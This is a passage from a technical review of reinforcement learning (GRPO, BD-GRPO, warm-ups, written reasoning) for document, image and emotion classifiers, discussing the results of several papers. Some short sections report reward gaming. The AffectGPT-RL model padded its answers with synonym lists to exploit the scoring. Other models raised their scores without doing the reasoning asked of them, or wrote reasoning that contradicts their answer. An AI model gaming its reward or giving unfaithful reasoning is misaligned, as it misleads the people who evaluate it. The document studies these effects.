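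GRPO can correct a shortcut only on inputs where the model sometimes departs from it. Suppose a model has learned that "biopsy pending" means readmission and follows the rule every time. All eight rollouts are right where the cue gives the right label and wrong where it misleads, as with the biopsy patient, so the advantages are zero in both cases. Zhou and colleagues called an input "hard" if the teacher had failed on it in all four attempts. On paper reviews, the model gave eight wrong answers for 54% of the hard inputs, so it could not learn from them with plain GRPO.

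### Lucky guesses

Mixed groups have their own weakness when there are few labels, because a rollout can be right by luck. Wang and colleagues split the chance of a right answer into two parts, p + (1 − p)/k, where p is the chance that the model reasons its way to the answer and k is the number of options to guess from. In an open-ended maths problem, the guessing part is close to zero. With two labels and p = 0.3, the guessing part is 0.35, so more than half of the right answers are guesses. GRPO rewards these guesses as much as the reasoned answers. In a group of 16 with one right answer, that answer gets an advantage of 3.87 even if it was a guess.

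Wang and colleagues' SignBalance gives every right answer the same fixed weight and scales the weights of the wrong ones so that the two sides still balance. They trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on maths with SignBalance and with GRPO. By my averages of their scores, SignBalance got 30.1 and GRPO 30.0 on four tests with open answers, and 43.1 and 38.5 on four tests with a small set of possible answers. Their argument predicts this pattern, but DAPO came close on the second set, with 42.8, and none of the eight tests involves classifying documents.

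Treating a classifier's guesses as random is also a simplification. A classifier that follows a surface cue is right more often than chance and gives the same answer each time, so most of its errors appear in groups where every answer is the same. Random guessing is a bigger concern on inputs where the classifier has no cue to follow.

### Balancing the classes, then dropping uniform groups

Zhou and colleagues address uniform groups with a variant called Balanced Dynamic GRPO (BD-GRPO). It builds each training batch of 16 inputs as follows.

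1. Set a quota for each label: eight and eight with two labels, or six, five and five with three.
2. For each label, draw six times as many candidate inputs as the quota requires, 96 in all.
3. Have the current model write eight rollouts for every candidate.
4. Discard the uniform groups and keep the first mixed ones until each label has filled its quota. If a label runs short, fill the gap with random inputs that have the same label.

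The discarding step comes from *DAPO*, which calls it dynamic sampling. In that paper, it raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on a maths competition from 42 to 50 points, the largest gain from any single change in the recipe. Without it, a random batch of 16 paper reviews would contain only about 3.5 mixed groups. The filter also increases the share of hard inputs in the batches without a hand-designed curriculum, since they make up 14.8% of the paper-review training set but 29.5% of the mixed groups.

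Zhou and colleagues tested the two parts by removing one at a time. These are macro-F1 scores on the test sets:

| Training | Contracts | Paper reviews | Readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.817 | 0.821 | 0.620 |
| BD-GRPO | 0.851 | 0.825 | 0.652 |
| Without class balancing | 0.857 | 0.823 | 0.586 |
| Without the filter | 0.841 | 0.817 | 0.645 |

The filter adds about one point or less, though the comparison is imperfect because the unfiltered runs also used a tighter clip and three times as many training steps. The filter clearly saves time. BD-GRPO finished in 1.6 to 3.9 hours on four GPUs, versus 6.4 to 7.7 hours without the filter, even though BD-GRPO generates six times as many rollouts per step.

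Balancing made almost no difference on two of the tasks but mattered greatly for readmission. Without it, the model predicted readmission for 6% of patients, when the true rate was 22%, and its macro-F1 fell below its starting value.

I think the reward explains this collapse better than any fault in the algorithm does. Always answering "not readmitted" is right for 78% of patients, so a label-only reward on an unbalanced sample favors that answer. When the notes leave the outcome unclear, leaning towards the common label is the easiest way to increase the reward. The drift also reinforces itself, because the more often all eight rollouts say "not readmitted", the fewer mixed groups remain to correct it. Imbalance alone does not cause the collapse, since the rarest contract label covers only 11% of cases and the model did slightly better there without balancing. But a contract usually contains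 enough information to determine its label, while a discharge summary often doesn't show whether the patient will return.

One measure of explanation quality rose from 0.057 to 0.080 during the collapse, because it is easier to write a well-supported case for "not readmitted". That score alone would have made the failed model look like an improvement.

These results all come from a single random seed. The gains from the whole reinforcement learning stage are statistically significant on contracts and readmission but not on paper reviews, and Zhou and colleagues don't report significance tests for the separate parts. During training, the share of right answers on hard paper reviews rose from about 8% to 23%, while it stayed around 93% on the easy ones. So the trained model gets some of the cases that the teacher missed right, but it still gets most of them wrong.

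### When filtering by difficulty backfires

Li, Yu and Wang (2026), in *From SFT to RL*, tried a similar filter, and it made their model worse. Their task was to find security flaws in C and C++ code, using pairs of a flawed function and its repaired version. They measured the percentage of attempts in which the model both found the flaw in the first version and recognised that it was gone from the second. Before reinforcement learning, they had the fine-tuned model try each pair eight times, then dropped the pairs it always got right or always got wrong.

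| Order of the training data | All data | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 18.77 | 16.02 |
| Easy to hard | 18.78 | 15.71 |
| Easy to hard, both versions in one batch | 18.90 | 17.07 |

With random order, the filter lowered the score by 2.75 points, or about 15%. The filtered model was still 15.7% better than the model before reinforcement learning, so the filter removed only part of the gain.

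Both teams trained the same base model, Qwen3-4B, and dropped uniform groups, but probably the most important difference is when they dropped them. A uniform group contributes nothing to training at the step when the model produces it, so skipping it then loses nothing. Zhou and colleagues repeated the check at every step with the current model and returned discarded inputs to the pool. Over 260 steps, they drew about 25,000 candidates from some 8,500 training reviews, so each review got about three chances on average. Li and colleagues ran the check only once, so a flaw that the model could not find at the start never returned to training, even if the model had since become able to find it.

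A one-time check on eight attempts is also noisy. If the model solves an input 10% of the time, it will fail all eight attempts 43% of the time, and reinforcement learning could improve its performance on such inputs.

The second difference is which inputs the filter removes. Most of Zhou and colleagues' uniform groups are all right, so their filter mainly removes inputs that the model already handles well. Li and colleagues' data are weighted heavily towards pairs that the model nearly always fails, so the filter removes hard examples, which are most of what the model has left to learn. The rewards also differed. Li and colleagues required the model to name the true cause of the flaw, which makes all-wrong groups even more common.

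*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that filtering at every step steers training towards problems of middling difficulty, because hard inputs seldom produce a mix of right and wrong answers and so keep being dropped. It proposes sampling more answers for hard inputs instead. When every answer in a group is wrong, *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) proposes replacing one with a correct answer that the model gave to the same input earlier. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) concludes that dynamic sampling adds substantial overhead and does not guarantee better results.

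*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) raises the subtler objection that on hard inputs the filter strengthens the penalty for wrong answers far more than the reward for right ones. Suppose the model solves an input 5% of the time. A wrong answer will usually be in an all-wrong group, where its advantage is zero. Removing those groups makes the average penalty on a wrong answer about 3.3 times as large. A right answer is almost never in an all-right group on such an input, so its average reward hardly changes, and the model learns mostly what to avoid. This should matter less for a classifier with two labels, where avoiding one label means choosing the other, than in maths, where there are many other ways to be wrong.

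### The warm-up before reinforcement learning

GRPO can strengthen only answers that the model already produces some of the time. *DeepSeekMath* reports that reinforcement learning made the model more consistent. The majority answer among several samples was right more often, but the chance that at least one sample was right did not rise.

For this reason, developers usually begin with a warm-up, a round of supervised fine-tuning on the same task. He and colleagues measured its effect on four public datasets by running reinforcement learning with and without it. These are their accuracy scores:

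| Training | Sentiment | Type of text edit | App category | News topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.75 | 55.02 | 57.41 | 58.13 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 76.90 | 62.28 | 59.79 | 61.92 |
| Warm-up only | 94.15 | 85.08 | 63.76 | 63.30 |
| Warm-up, then reinforcement learning | 94.50 | 85.86 | 64.91 | 64.04 |

Comparing the last row with the second gives the paper's headline figure, an average relative gain of 18.18% from the warm-up. Most of this gain comes from the fine-tuning itself rather than reinforcement learning, which added between 0.35 and 1.15 points. Without a warm-up, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the text-edit task by seven points but lowered macro-F1 by two, which suggests a drift towards the common labels, as on the readmission task.

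He and colleagues ran these tests with Reinforce++, a related algorithm that does not need a group of answers for each input. In their comparison, it trained a more accurate classifier than GRPO did, and in less time. They got their best results when the model answered without written reasoning, so it is unclear what the reasoning contributes.

Jungo and Fischer's results are weak evidence that GRPO makes a classifier depend less on the quirks of its training data than supervised fine-tuning does. They trained a model to sort scanned documents into 16 classes, using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO with no warm-up. On test documents from the same collection, fine-tuning scored 85.62% and GRPO scored 77.50%, and they suspect that unstable training explains part of the gap. On a newer collection of documents from the web, GRPO scored 96.21% and fine-tuning scored 94.23%. The evidence is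 weak because this second gap is only about 20 documents out of 1,002, and because the newer collection was evidently an easier test, since both models scored higher on it.

A warm-up can also go on too long. Li and colleagues started GRPO from models with different amounts of fine-tuning. No fine-tuning gave by far the worst result, but five passes through the data gave a score 9.1% lower than three. The number of flaws the model could find at least once in eight attempts also fell sharply. In one example, a function uses a block of memory without first checking whether the system provided it. The model with the three-pass warm-up learned to consider that possibility and found the flaw, while the model with the five-pass warm-up missed it.

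Li and colleagues blame a loss of exploration, arguing that after too much fine-tuning, the model's answers become too alike for training to find anything better among them. Another of their experiments supports this explanation. DPO, which learns from a fixed set of better and worse answers and doesn't depend on fresh samples from the model, kept improving with more warm-up, scoring 34.9% higher after five passes than after one.

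The table of uniform groups suggests why there is a best amount of warm-up fine-tuning. Early in the warm-up, many groups are all wrong. Further fine-tuning turns some of them into mixed groups, but too much turns mixed groups into uniform ones, which are all correct where the model has learned the case and all wrong where it has settled on a mistake. The best starting point for GRPO may therefore not be the checkpoint with the highest score. Zhou and colleagues limited their warm-up to two passes over the inputs that the teacher had labelled correctly, so the model had not yet trained on the hard ones. Before starting reinforcement learning, a developer can compare checkpoints by sampling eight answers per training input from each and counting the mixed groups.

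## When reinforcement learning helps, does the written reasoning deserve the credit?

In reinforcement learning with written reasoning, the model writes an argument before its label and gets a reward for the right label over many attempts. If the classifier improves, either the reasoning or the reward training could be the cause. Separating them requires training the same model twice with the same data and algorithm, once with reasoning before the label and once without. Few researchers have done this for text classification. In the cases described here, the two versions scored within a few tenths of a point of each other. In image classification, the version without reasoning usually scored higher.

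### Three text classifiers

He and colleagues ran their reasoning experiments with one model, Qwen2.5-7B, on one dataset. The task is to label the purpose of an edit to a scientific text, given the original and edited sentences. They chose this task because comparing two sentences should take more reasoning than their other tasks, so the test favours reasoning.

They compared three output formats. In the first, the model gives the label and then a short reason, which counts as answering directly because the reason comes too late to affect the label. In the second, the short reason comes first, and in the third, the model thinks at length before giving the label. After a warm-up on labels alone, followed by reinforcement learning, the direct format reached 85.86%, the short reason first 85.64% and long thinking 84.60%. Their percentages imply a test set of about 2,300 edits, so the first two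 formats differ by about five edits, and another training run could easily reverse their order. Long thinking got about 29 fewer edits right than the direct format.

The written reasons also became shorter as training went on. He and colleagues take this as a sign that the reward taught the model to drop steps it didn't need. The shortening also complicates the comparison, because a model that writes very short reasons is nearly answering directly, so we would expect similar scores.

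Reasoning did help in one condition. When reinforcement learning started from the base model with no warm-up, the model scored 62.28% when it wrote a short reason before the label, 53.33% when it gave the label directly and 46.58% when it used long thinking. But all three scores are more than 20 points below what is possible with a warm-up on labels. A warm-up on reasoning did less well than one on labels, reaching 79.50% after reinforcement learning. For that warm-up, DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, wrote three traces for each training example, and He and colleagues kept an example only if all three ended in the right label. The filter may partly explain the lower score, since it removes edits that were hard for DeepSeek-R1.

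This is weak evidence for a general rule. The results cover only one model and one dataset. They also list the three formats as ways of prompting a trained model, so the top scores may come from one model prompted in three ways rather than from three separate training runs.

Two other teams tried both formats on text. In *Trustworthiness-as-Reward*, Zhao, Shen and Pan (2025) trained a 7B model to assign up to fifteen categories to medical abstracts, either directly or after answering fifteen yes-or-no questions about the abstract. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes a model that screens requests to chatbots and the chatbots' replies, and can explain its verdict before or after giving it. The table below shows accuracy for the edits, F1 for the abstracts and the reported scores for the safety filter.

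| Task | Supervised only, label first | Supervised only, reasoning first | After reinforcement learning, label first | After reinforcement learning, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits to scientific text | 76.60 | 69.81 | 85.86 | 85.64 |
| Categories of medical abstracts | 81.96 | 78.64 | 81.94 | 82.11 |
| Unsafe requests | 78.54 | 78.39 | 79.75 | 79.84 |
| Unsafe replies | 80.63 | 78.34 | 80.58 | 80.89 |

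Before reinforcement learning, the reasoning-first format scored lower than the label-first format in every row, by as much as 6.8 points. Afterwards, the two were within about 0.3 points of each other. Reinforcement learning made up the loss that reasoning had caused, but on the abstracts and the unsafe replies the label-first model was already about as good without it. On the edits, the label-first model seems to gain nine points from reinforcement learning, but most of that gain probably comes from adjusting to the output format, since He and colleagues' best warm-up model had already scored 85.08% with a prompt that suited it.

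Classifiers with equal F1 scores can behave differently. On the medical abstracts, the model that answered directly had a precision of 0.865 and a recall of 0.778. With the fifteen questions, precision fell to 0.774 and recall rose to 0.874. Going through the categories one at a time made the model find more of the true ones but also add more false ones, which could suit someone who wants to miss as little as possible.

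Zhao and colleagues also measured how often the model answered its fifteen questions correctly. When they used reinforcement learning without a warm-up, F1 rose from 0.342 to 0.638, while the rate of correct answers stayed close to zero (0.024 before, 0.003 after). So the model got much better at the task without doing the reasoning the prompt asked for.

Their best result, an F1 of 0.835, came from adding the accuracy of those answers to the reward. This is the one sign in the text experiments that reasoning can improve classification when the reward depends on whether the reasoning is correct. The gain over the best supervised model without reasoning is 0.015, although their abstract gives it as about 0.15. The questions are also built from the definitions of the fifteen categories, so rewarding correct answers is close to rewarding correct labels a second time.

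### Eleven image datasets

The largest comparison uses images. In *To Think or Not To Think*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that reads images and text, on eleven public datasets covering everyday objects, pets, flowers, food, cars, aircraft, scenes, textures, human actions and satellite photos. Training used only four images per class, and the model chose its answer from a list of class names in the prompt.

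One version trained with GRPO, wrote its thinking before the answer, and earned the usual rewards for format and label. The other was told to answer directly and earned a reward only if its whole output matched the class name exactly, so any extra text cost it the point. A third model had ordinary supervised fine-tuning. In a second experiment, the researchers trained on half of the classes in each dataset and tested on both halves. These are the average accuracies:

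| Training | All classes | Half of classes, seen in training | Other half, never seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.21 | 62.10 | 66.27 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 70.65 | 67.40 | 70.73 |
| GRPO with thinking | 81.25 | 81.17 | 79.15 |
| GRPO without thinking | 84.39 | 83.42 | 81.88 |

The version without thinking did better on nine of the eleven datasets, tied on aircraft and lost on pets. (The researchers report ten wins in the text of the paper.) The largest gap was on cars, 92.50 against 80.24. On the four datasets where the researchers tested both model sizes, the lead shrank from 7.4 points to 4.6 with the 7B model. Training without thinking was also much faster. On ImageNet it took 94 minutes, compared with 1,587 with thinking and 35 for supervised fine-tuning.

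Most of thinking's lead over supervised fine-tuning comes from two datasets. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the model's score from 70.80 to 41.60 on ImageNet and from 63.83 to 41.66 on SUN397, a dataset of scenes. Li, Zhong and colleagues suspect that the very long lists of class names in those prompts caused the drops. Without these two datasets, the averages are 77.1 for supervised fine-tuning, 79.7 for GRPO with thinking and 83.2 for GRPO without it. Thinking's lead over supervised fine-tuning falls from 10.6 points to 2.6, but GRPO with thinking still trails the version that answers directly by about the same margin.

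The same setup can also favour reasoning. On MathVista, a set of maths problems with pictures, the 7B model scored 64.60 after training with thinking and 59.10 without. The 2B model did better without thinking even there, except on word problems. When the researchers rewarded either format and let the model settle on one, the 2B model stopped using thinking on every non-classification task where they counted its responses. The 7B model always used thinking on maths and never on visual puzzles.

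Two other teams also report that the effect of reasoning depends on the type of task. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Suitability of Reinforcement Fine-Tuning to Visual Tasks*, designed a reward that pushes a model to think more, and found that this can help on complicated visual tasks and harm simple ones. *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) reports that long written reasoning makes models worse at telling similar images apart, both when they write it at test time and when they train with it.

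It is unclear how far this carries over to text. A classifier that can't tell two car models apart won't see the difference by writing about it, whereas the fact that determines the label of a contract or a discharge summary is already in words.

### Generalisation without reasoning

One of the better arguments for reinforcement learning is that it generalises to labels and data the model has not seen. Jungo and Fischer trained document classifiers with GRPO and with supervised learning on 10 of 16 document types, then tested them on the other six, with only those six labels in the prompt. The GRPO model classified 78.65% of the documents correctly and the supervised model 43.23%. The supervised model had largely memorised its labels. When given documents of the ten familiar types but only the six new labels to choose from, it still gave the correct familiar label 76.79% of the time, compared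 with 9.82% for the GRPO model. *Improving Generalization in Intent Detection* (2025) reports the same advantage for a text task, identifying what a user wants from a digital assistant, when one of the intents is left out of the training data.

In the document experiment, the GRPO model wrote out its reasoning and the supervised model didn't, so the reasoning could explain why the GRPO model generalised better. Jungo and Fischer tested this by inserting an empty reasoning section at test time to make the model answer immediately. Accuracy on the new types fell from 78.65% to 58.33%. But in about a third of the responses, the model put its reasoning inside the answer section, where the scoring program couldn't extract a label, so the fall reflects formatting failures as well as the loss of reasoning. For a second model, which had supervised fine-tuning before GRPO, the same change moved accuracy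 on the new types only from 48.44% to 50.00%. Jungo and Fischer did not train a GRPO model without reasoning, so the experiment can't show whether the reasoning caused the better generalisation.

The image study includes the missing version, GRPO without thinking. On classes that the model had never seen, GRPO with thinking beat supervised fine-tuning by 8.4 points, and GRPO without thinking beat it by 11.2. The model therefore didn't need to write out its reasoning to generalise better. The gain more likely came from the training signal. Supervised fine-tuning pushes the model towards one exact string for each input, whereas GRPO reinforces answers that the model already gives some of the time, so it disturbs less of what the model could already do.

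Li, Zhong and colleagues also tested each trained model on the ten datasets it had not trained on. Training on one dataset improved accuracy on most of the others, with or without thinking, and the version without thinking improved more except when the test was on pets or aircraft. They show these gains only in a colour chart, without an average. Training sometimes reduced accuracy on other datasets. For instance, training on satellite photos could lower accuracy on pets. When they prompted the thinking-trained model to answer at once, it often did better on unfamiliar datasets than when it reasoned, but worse on the dataset it had trained on.

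### Why writing first can slow training

Reasoning could harm a model during training or when it answers test questions. To separate the two effects, Li, Zhong and colleagues took the 2B model trained with thinking on a spatial task (judging counts, positions and distances in photos) and gave it an empty thinking section at test time. Its score rose from 70.36 to 71.72, still below the 76.76 of the model trained without thinking, so most of the harm to the small model happened during training. For the 7B model, the empty section closed the whole gap between training with and without thinking.

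They also trained a version that gives its answer before its reasoning. It scored 73.65 on the spatial task, about halfway between the other two versions. On image classification with the 7B model, it scored 80.85, against 77.29 for thinking first and 81.93 for no thinking. They argue that text before the answer slows learning because the label then depends on whatever the model happened to write.

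The GRPO formula suggests a reason for the other half of the gap. GRPO spreads one advantage evenly over an answer's tokens, so a label that takes up three tokens of a 60-token answer receives only a twentieth of the update, while a label that is the whole answer receives all of it. Putting the reasoning after the label removes the first problem but not this one. None of these studies tested this explanation directly.

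The reasoning that the small models wrote was often not worth generating. The 2B model tended to write something like "This is a photo of" followed by the class name, which only repeats the answer. The 7B model wrote more substantial reasoning but did not always follow it. Shown a picture of fabric, it concluded "pleated" in its reasoning and then answered "wrinkled", which was correct. Li, Zhong and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the conclusion of the reasoning with the final answer. Where the two disagreed, the final answer was right much more often. A label-only reward does not directly correct this mismatch, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use the reasoning as an explanation, even if accuracy is fine.

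Disagreement also went with lower accuracy overall, which could mean that consistency helps or just that the model contradicts itself on hard inputs.

### Emotions in video clips

Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AffectGPT-RL*, trained a model to name a person's emotions from the picture, sound and words of a video clip. The model may use any emotion words, but the scoring merges synonyms and groups specific emotions under broader ones, which makes the task close to classification with a fixed set of labels.

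The model first learned from 31,327 clips, using written descriptions of each clip as its reasoning, and then trained with GRPO on 1,000 clips that people had labelled carefully. Removing the reasoning from both stages raised the score, though the comparison appears only as a bar chart. The model without reasoning scored 68.39, while supervised training on the same two datasets scored 62.84, so reinforcement learning added about 5.6 points without written reasoning.

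Part of that score reflects a loophole. Extra synonyms carried no penalty, so the model learned to produce long lists of emotion words, which made a match more likely. Length penalties stopped this and lowered the score only slightly, to between 67.60 and 68.05, so nearly all of the gain remained.

Lian and colleagues offer two explanations for why reasoning hurt: the descriptions used as reasoning were coarse and noisy, and writing them distracted the model from the task. If the first is right, better reasoning data could change the result. They also tried rewarding the reasoning itself. Rewarding correct emotion words inside the reasoning worked about as well as rewarding the answer. Rewarding reasoning that another model judged to fit the video left the classifier worse than it had been before reinforcement learning.

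### When a model trained not to think starts thinking

All of these comparisons assume that the version "without thinking" really doesn't think. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a reason to check this in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They studied Qwen3, a family of hybrid models that can write a long block of thinking before the answer or, with a switch in the prompt, skip it. They used GRPO to train three sizes (1.7B, 4B and 8B) on maths problems with thinking switched off, and tested them on 90 problems from AIME, an American maths competition.

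The 8B model's accuracy rose from 17% to 43%. Its answers also grew from about 2,700 tokens to 7,200, and words such as "wait" became ten times as common. Zhu and colleagues asked whether the model had learned new ways to solve problems or had slipped back into its old thinking mode, which scores 74%. They did this by changing the model's internals:

- **Scaling the update.** They multiplied the change that training had made to the parameters, without training further. Accuracy rose as far as 72% but never passed the original thinking mode. The model also started to write the marker that closes a block of thinking, although it had never opened one.
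- **Swapping internal states.** They found a small part of the internal state, eight dimensions per layer, that separates the two modes. Putting the original model's values back into that part removed 75% of the gain from training. The same operation on a comparison set of eight dimensions removed 22%.

Their explanation is that right answers resembled the thinking mode slightly more than wrong answers to the same question did. GRPO reinforces right answers, so each step moves the model slightly towards that mode. A single training step on the original 8B model moved its internal state in that direction, but not when they shuffled the rewards within each group.

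This is strong evidence about maths, but Zhu and colleagues did not test classification, and there are good reasons to doubt that the effect carries over to the experiments above. Their "no thinking" mode skips only the separate thinking block, so the model can still work through a solution at length in its answer. In the image experiments, the exact-match reward is zero for any answer that contains working. Qwen2-VL, used in those experiments, and Qwen2.5, used in GenCLS++, also have no thinking mode to revert to.

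In classification, reinforcement learning seems to favour less reasoning before the answer. In work by He and colleagues, the reasons shrank during training. Li, Zhong and colleagues saw the length of the thinking drop suddenly at the same steps where accuracy jumped. Jungo and Fischer's model began to give its label before its reasoning, even though the reward asked for the opposite order. A simple explanation that fits both classification and competition maths is that GRPO strengthens whatever style goes with right answers, which is longer working in competition maths and a quick label in most classification.

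The effect could still matter for a classifier built on a hybrid model that is allowed to write freely with thinking switched off, for example to explain a verdict. If its answers get longer during training, comparing it with a thinking version no longer isolates the contribution of the reasoning. A developer can check for this by recording the average answer length before and after training. A change in the model's internal state that never appears in its text would be harder to detect, and nobody has looked for one in a model that outputs only a label.

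### An 8.7-point gain from written reasoning

The strongest result in favour of reasoning comes from a study without reinforcement learning. Henrichsen and Krebs (2025), in *Two-Stage Reasoning-Infused Learning*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, to sort short texts into six emotions. They trained one copy of the model on about 350,000 examples from maths, code and science to write reasoning for a given question and answer. That copy then wrote a reason for each of 16,000 labelled texts. A second copy learned to produce the reason and then the label, while a baseline learned to produce only the label. On 2,000 test texts, the reasoning version scored 58.4% and the baseline 49.7%.

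The gap is too large to be chance in the choice of test texts, but the baseline is weak. Always answering "joy" would score 34.8%, so the baseline model, trained on 16,000 examples, beat a constant guess by only 15 points. The second baseline, GPT-4.1 with no training, scored 32.0%, below even the constant guess. A capable model shouldn't do that badly on six common emotions. The paper's prompt for its own models asks for the emotion in the text without listing the six options. If GPT-4.1 got the same prompt, it would have lost points for sensible answers such as "happiness".

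A more basic problem is that the training settings suggest part of the 8.7-point difference, and possibly most of it, came from more training. Both classifiers went through the training texts once, packed into sequences of up to 8,192 tokens, with one update after every 16 sequences. If a text with its prompt and label takes about 70 tokens, the whole training set fills about 137 sequences, enough for eight or nine updates. The schedule raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten updates, so the baseline may never have reached the full rate. If the reasons add 50 tokens to each example, the reasoning version would have got about 15 updates. These counts are estimates based on assumed text lengths.

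The gain was also uneven across labels. Accuracy rose by 19.6 points on sadness and 18.2 on fear, did not change on love, and fell from 13.8% to 1.5% on surprise, the rarest label. Some of the reasons were plainly wrong. For "i feel a little shaky and insecure", the model wrote that shakiness could come from excitement and chose "joy". The generator had the correct label whenever it wrote a training reason, so it learned to justify a known answer rather than to find one.

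A fair rerun would train the label-only model until its accuracy on held-out texts stopped rising. It would also add a version that writes the same reason after the label, with the same extra text and number of updates as the reason-first model. Any remaining advantage for the reason-first model would then have to come from reasoning before it answers.

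## Do trained reasoners do better on long documents and structured records?

Reasoning before answering should help more with a contract or a discharge summary than with a tweet, because the deciding fact may be in one clause among thousands of words. The fullest test of this used EXTC, the classifier that got the biopsy patient right. On three kinds of long document, it labels about as accurately as an ordinary fine-tuned classifier, or slightly more so, and its explanations score much higher. Results are more mixed for coded patient histories and tables, where reinforcement learning can push a model towards a few frequent answers and decision-tree methods are hard to beat when labelled data are plentiful.

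### Learning a rulebook from errors

Zhou and colleagues train EXTC in three stages, the first of which produces a rulebook in plain English. Each rule has a label, a trigger pattern, a list of exceptions and some examples. A rule either assigns its label to a document or abstains. If every rule abstains, the document gets a default label, such as "not readmitted". If rules assign different labels, the document gets the one that ranks highest in a fixed order of priority.

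The rulebook starts empty. In each of six rounds, the procedure takes 30 labelled documents and uses language models in three roles:

1. The first model reads one document and one rule at a time and decides whether the rule fires.
2. The second model examines the errors. Where a rule fired wrongly, it proposes exceptions. Where no rule fired and the default label was wrong, it describes the pattern that the rulebook missed.
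3. The third model turns these notes into candidate rules, which are either narrower versions of old rules or new ones.

Every candidate rule stays in a pool. After each round, a search picks the set of up to eight rules with the highest score, which is macro-F1 on 400 other labelled documents minus 0.0025 per rule.

Keeping the rules independent makes this search feasible. With 30 candidates, the first model makes 30 × 400, or 12,000, calls, and the program stores the results. It can then work out the predictions of any combination without calling a model again. There are about 8.7 million ways to choose up to eight rules from 30, so testing each combination with new calls would take too many.

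One of the contract rules shows how exceptions arise. The model reads a non-disclosure agreement and a statement, then decides whether the agreement supports the statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. Under the rule, the answer is "contradiction" when the agreement requires the recipient to return or destroy confidential information and the statement is that the recipient may keep some.

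Suppose the agreement requires the recipient to return or destroy all copies on termination, and the statement says that the recipient may make copies for use during the term. Both texts are about copies, which triggers a broad version of the rule. But the correct label is "not mentioned", because the clause covers what happens to copies on termination, not whether the recipient may make them. The second model receives the rule, the document, the wrong label and the right one, and proposes a restriction. The third model keeps the trigger, adds an exception for statements about the right to make copies, and stores the case as an example. The finished rule contains both, along with four other exceptions.

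The cancer rule from the readmission case has five exceptions of the same kind. The final rulebooks are short, with five rules for contracts, two for peer reviews and four for readmission. One of the review rules predicts rejection but is named "Positive-leaning Mixed Reviews Override Critique", after its exceptions.

### Moving the rules into a small model

In the second stage, GPT-4.1 mini reads each training document with the rulebook and writes its reasoning and a label. It gets up to four attempts, and the first one with the correct label becomes a training example for Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-4B learns to produce the same reasoning and label from the document alone, and it doesn't have the rulebook in its prompt at test time either.

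The teacher failed all four attempts on 11% of the contract examples, 15% of the reviews and 21% of the discharge summaries. The small model first trains on these failed examples in the third stage, which uses BD-GRPO, the class-balanced reinforcement learning described earlier.

The trained model gives the same label as the rulebook on 85% to 90% of test documents. Where they differ, it corrects about twice as many errors as it adds. On contracts, for example, it corrected 10.2% of the labels and made 4.4% wrong. No approach did well on the hardest cases. Zhou and colleagues wrote new rules from the trained model's successes on documents the teacher had got wrong, and tested them on 108 hard discharge summaries. Average recall over the two labels rose from 0.437 to 0.505, about what random guessing would give.

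### Accuracy against a classification head

The three test sets contain 2,091 contract-statement pairs, the reviews of 655 conference papers, and 1,000 discharge summaries. The contracts and reviews average about 2,200 tokens, and the summaries about 3,200. The classification head in the table is built on the same 4-billion-parameter model as EXTC and was trained only on labels. The explanation scores run from 1 to 5.

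| Method | Contracts, macro-F1 | Reviews, macro-F1 | Readmission, macro-F1 | Contracts, explanation | Reviews, explanation | Readmission, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, prompted to reason | 0.743 | 0.789 | 0.517 | 4.31 | 3.18 | 3.58 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the rulebook | 0.790 | 0.795 | 0.597 | 4.33 | 3.32 | 3.65 |
| Classification head | 0.847 | 0.825 | 0.630 | 3.43 | 2.97 | 3.36 |
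| EXTC after distillation | 0.817 | 0.821 | 0.620 | 4.39 | 3.40 | 4.29 |
| EXTC, all three stages | 0.851 | 0.825 | 0.652 | 4.48 | 3.44 | 4.31 |

EXTC beats prompted reasoning by 10.8 points on contracts, 3.6 on reviews and 13.5 on readmission, and all three gains are statistically significant. But the plain classification head gets most of the same improvement, with gains of 10.4, 3.6 and 11.3 points.

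Zhou and colleagues did not test whether the 2.2-point lead over the head was significant. Their other tests suggest that it is too small to rely on. On the same 1,000 patients, a 2.3-point gain from distillation had a p-value of 0.16, and a 3.2-point gain from reinforcement learning had a p-value of 0.024.

After learning to write reasoning, the model scored below the head on all three tasks, and reinforcement learning then closed the gap, as in the text experiments in the previous section. No label-only version of the model received the same reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't show that the reasoning improved the labels.

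The rulebook seems to matter for readmission. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the second and third stages with a teacher that had no rulebook, the final macro-F1 was 0.846 on contracts, 0.817 on reviews and 0.607 on readmission. The first two scores are within a point of the full method's, but the third is 4.5 points lower and falls below the classification head's. A contract usually states the deciding fact, so a capable teacher may not need rules to find it. Knowing which kinds of patient are readmitted takes something more like experience, and the rulebook supplies some of that from labelled cases.

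The explanations are cheap once training is over. Zhou and colleagues estimate that labelling 1,000 contract examples costs $0.16 with EXTC, $0.11 with the classification head and $1.14 with GPT-4.1 mini. Training EXTC costs $39 to $50 in model calls and takes 3 to 6 hours on four GPUs, compared with about 2 hours for the head.

### How the explanations got their scores

Each test case comes with evidence for its true label: the passage that human annotators marked in a contract, the official summary of a paper's reviews, or a structured list of a patient's risk factors, such as other illnesses. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, scores each explanation against this evidence. To earn a 5, an explanation must connect the label to specific evidence through several steps. A general paraphrase gets a 3, and an explanation that reaches no verdict or makes a claim the evidence refutes gets a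 1.

A classification head produces no written explanation, so Zhou and colleagues built one from the document. They measured how strongly each token pushed the model towards its label, then selected the strongest 20-token windows until their total length matched EXTC's typical reasoning. The judge graded these excerpts.

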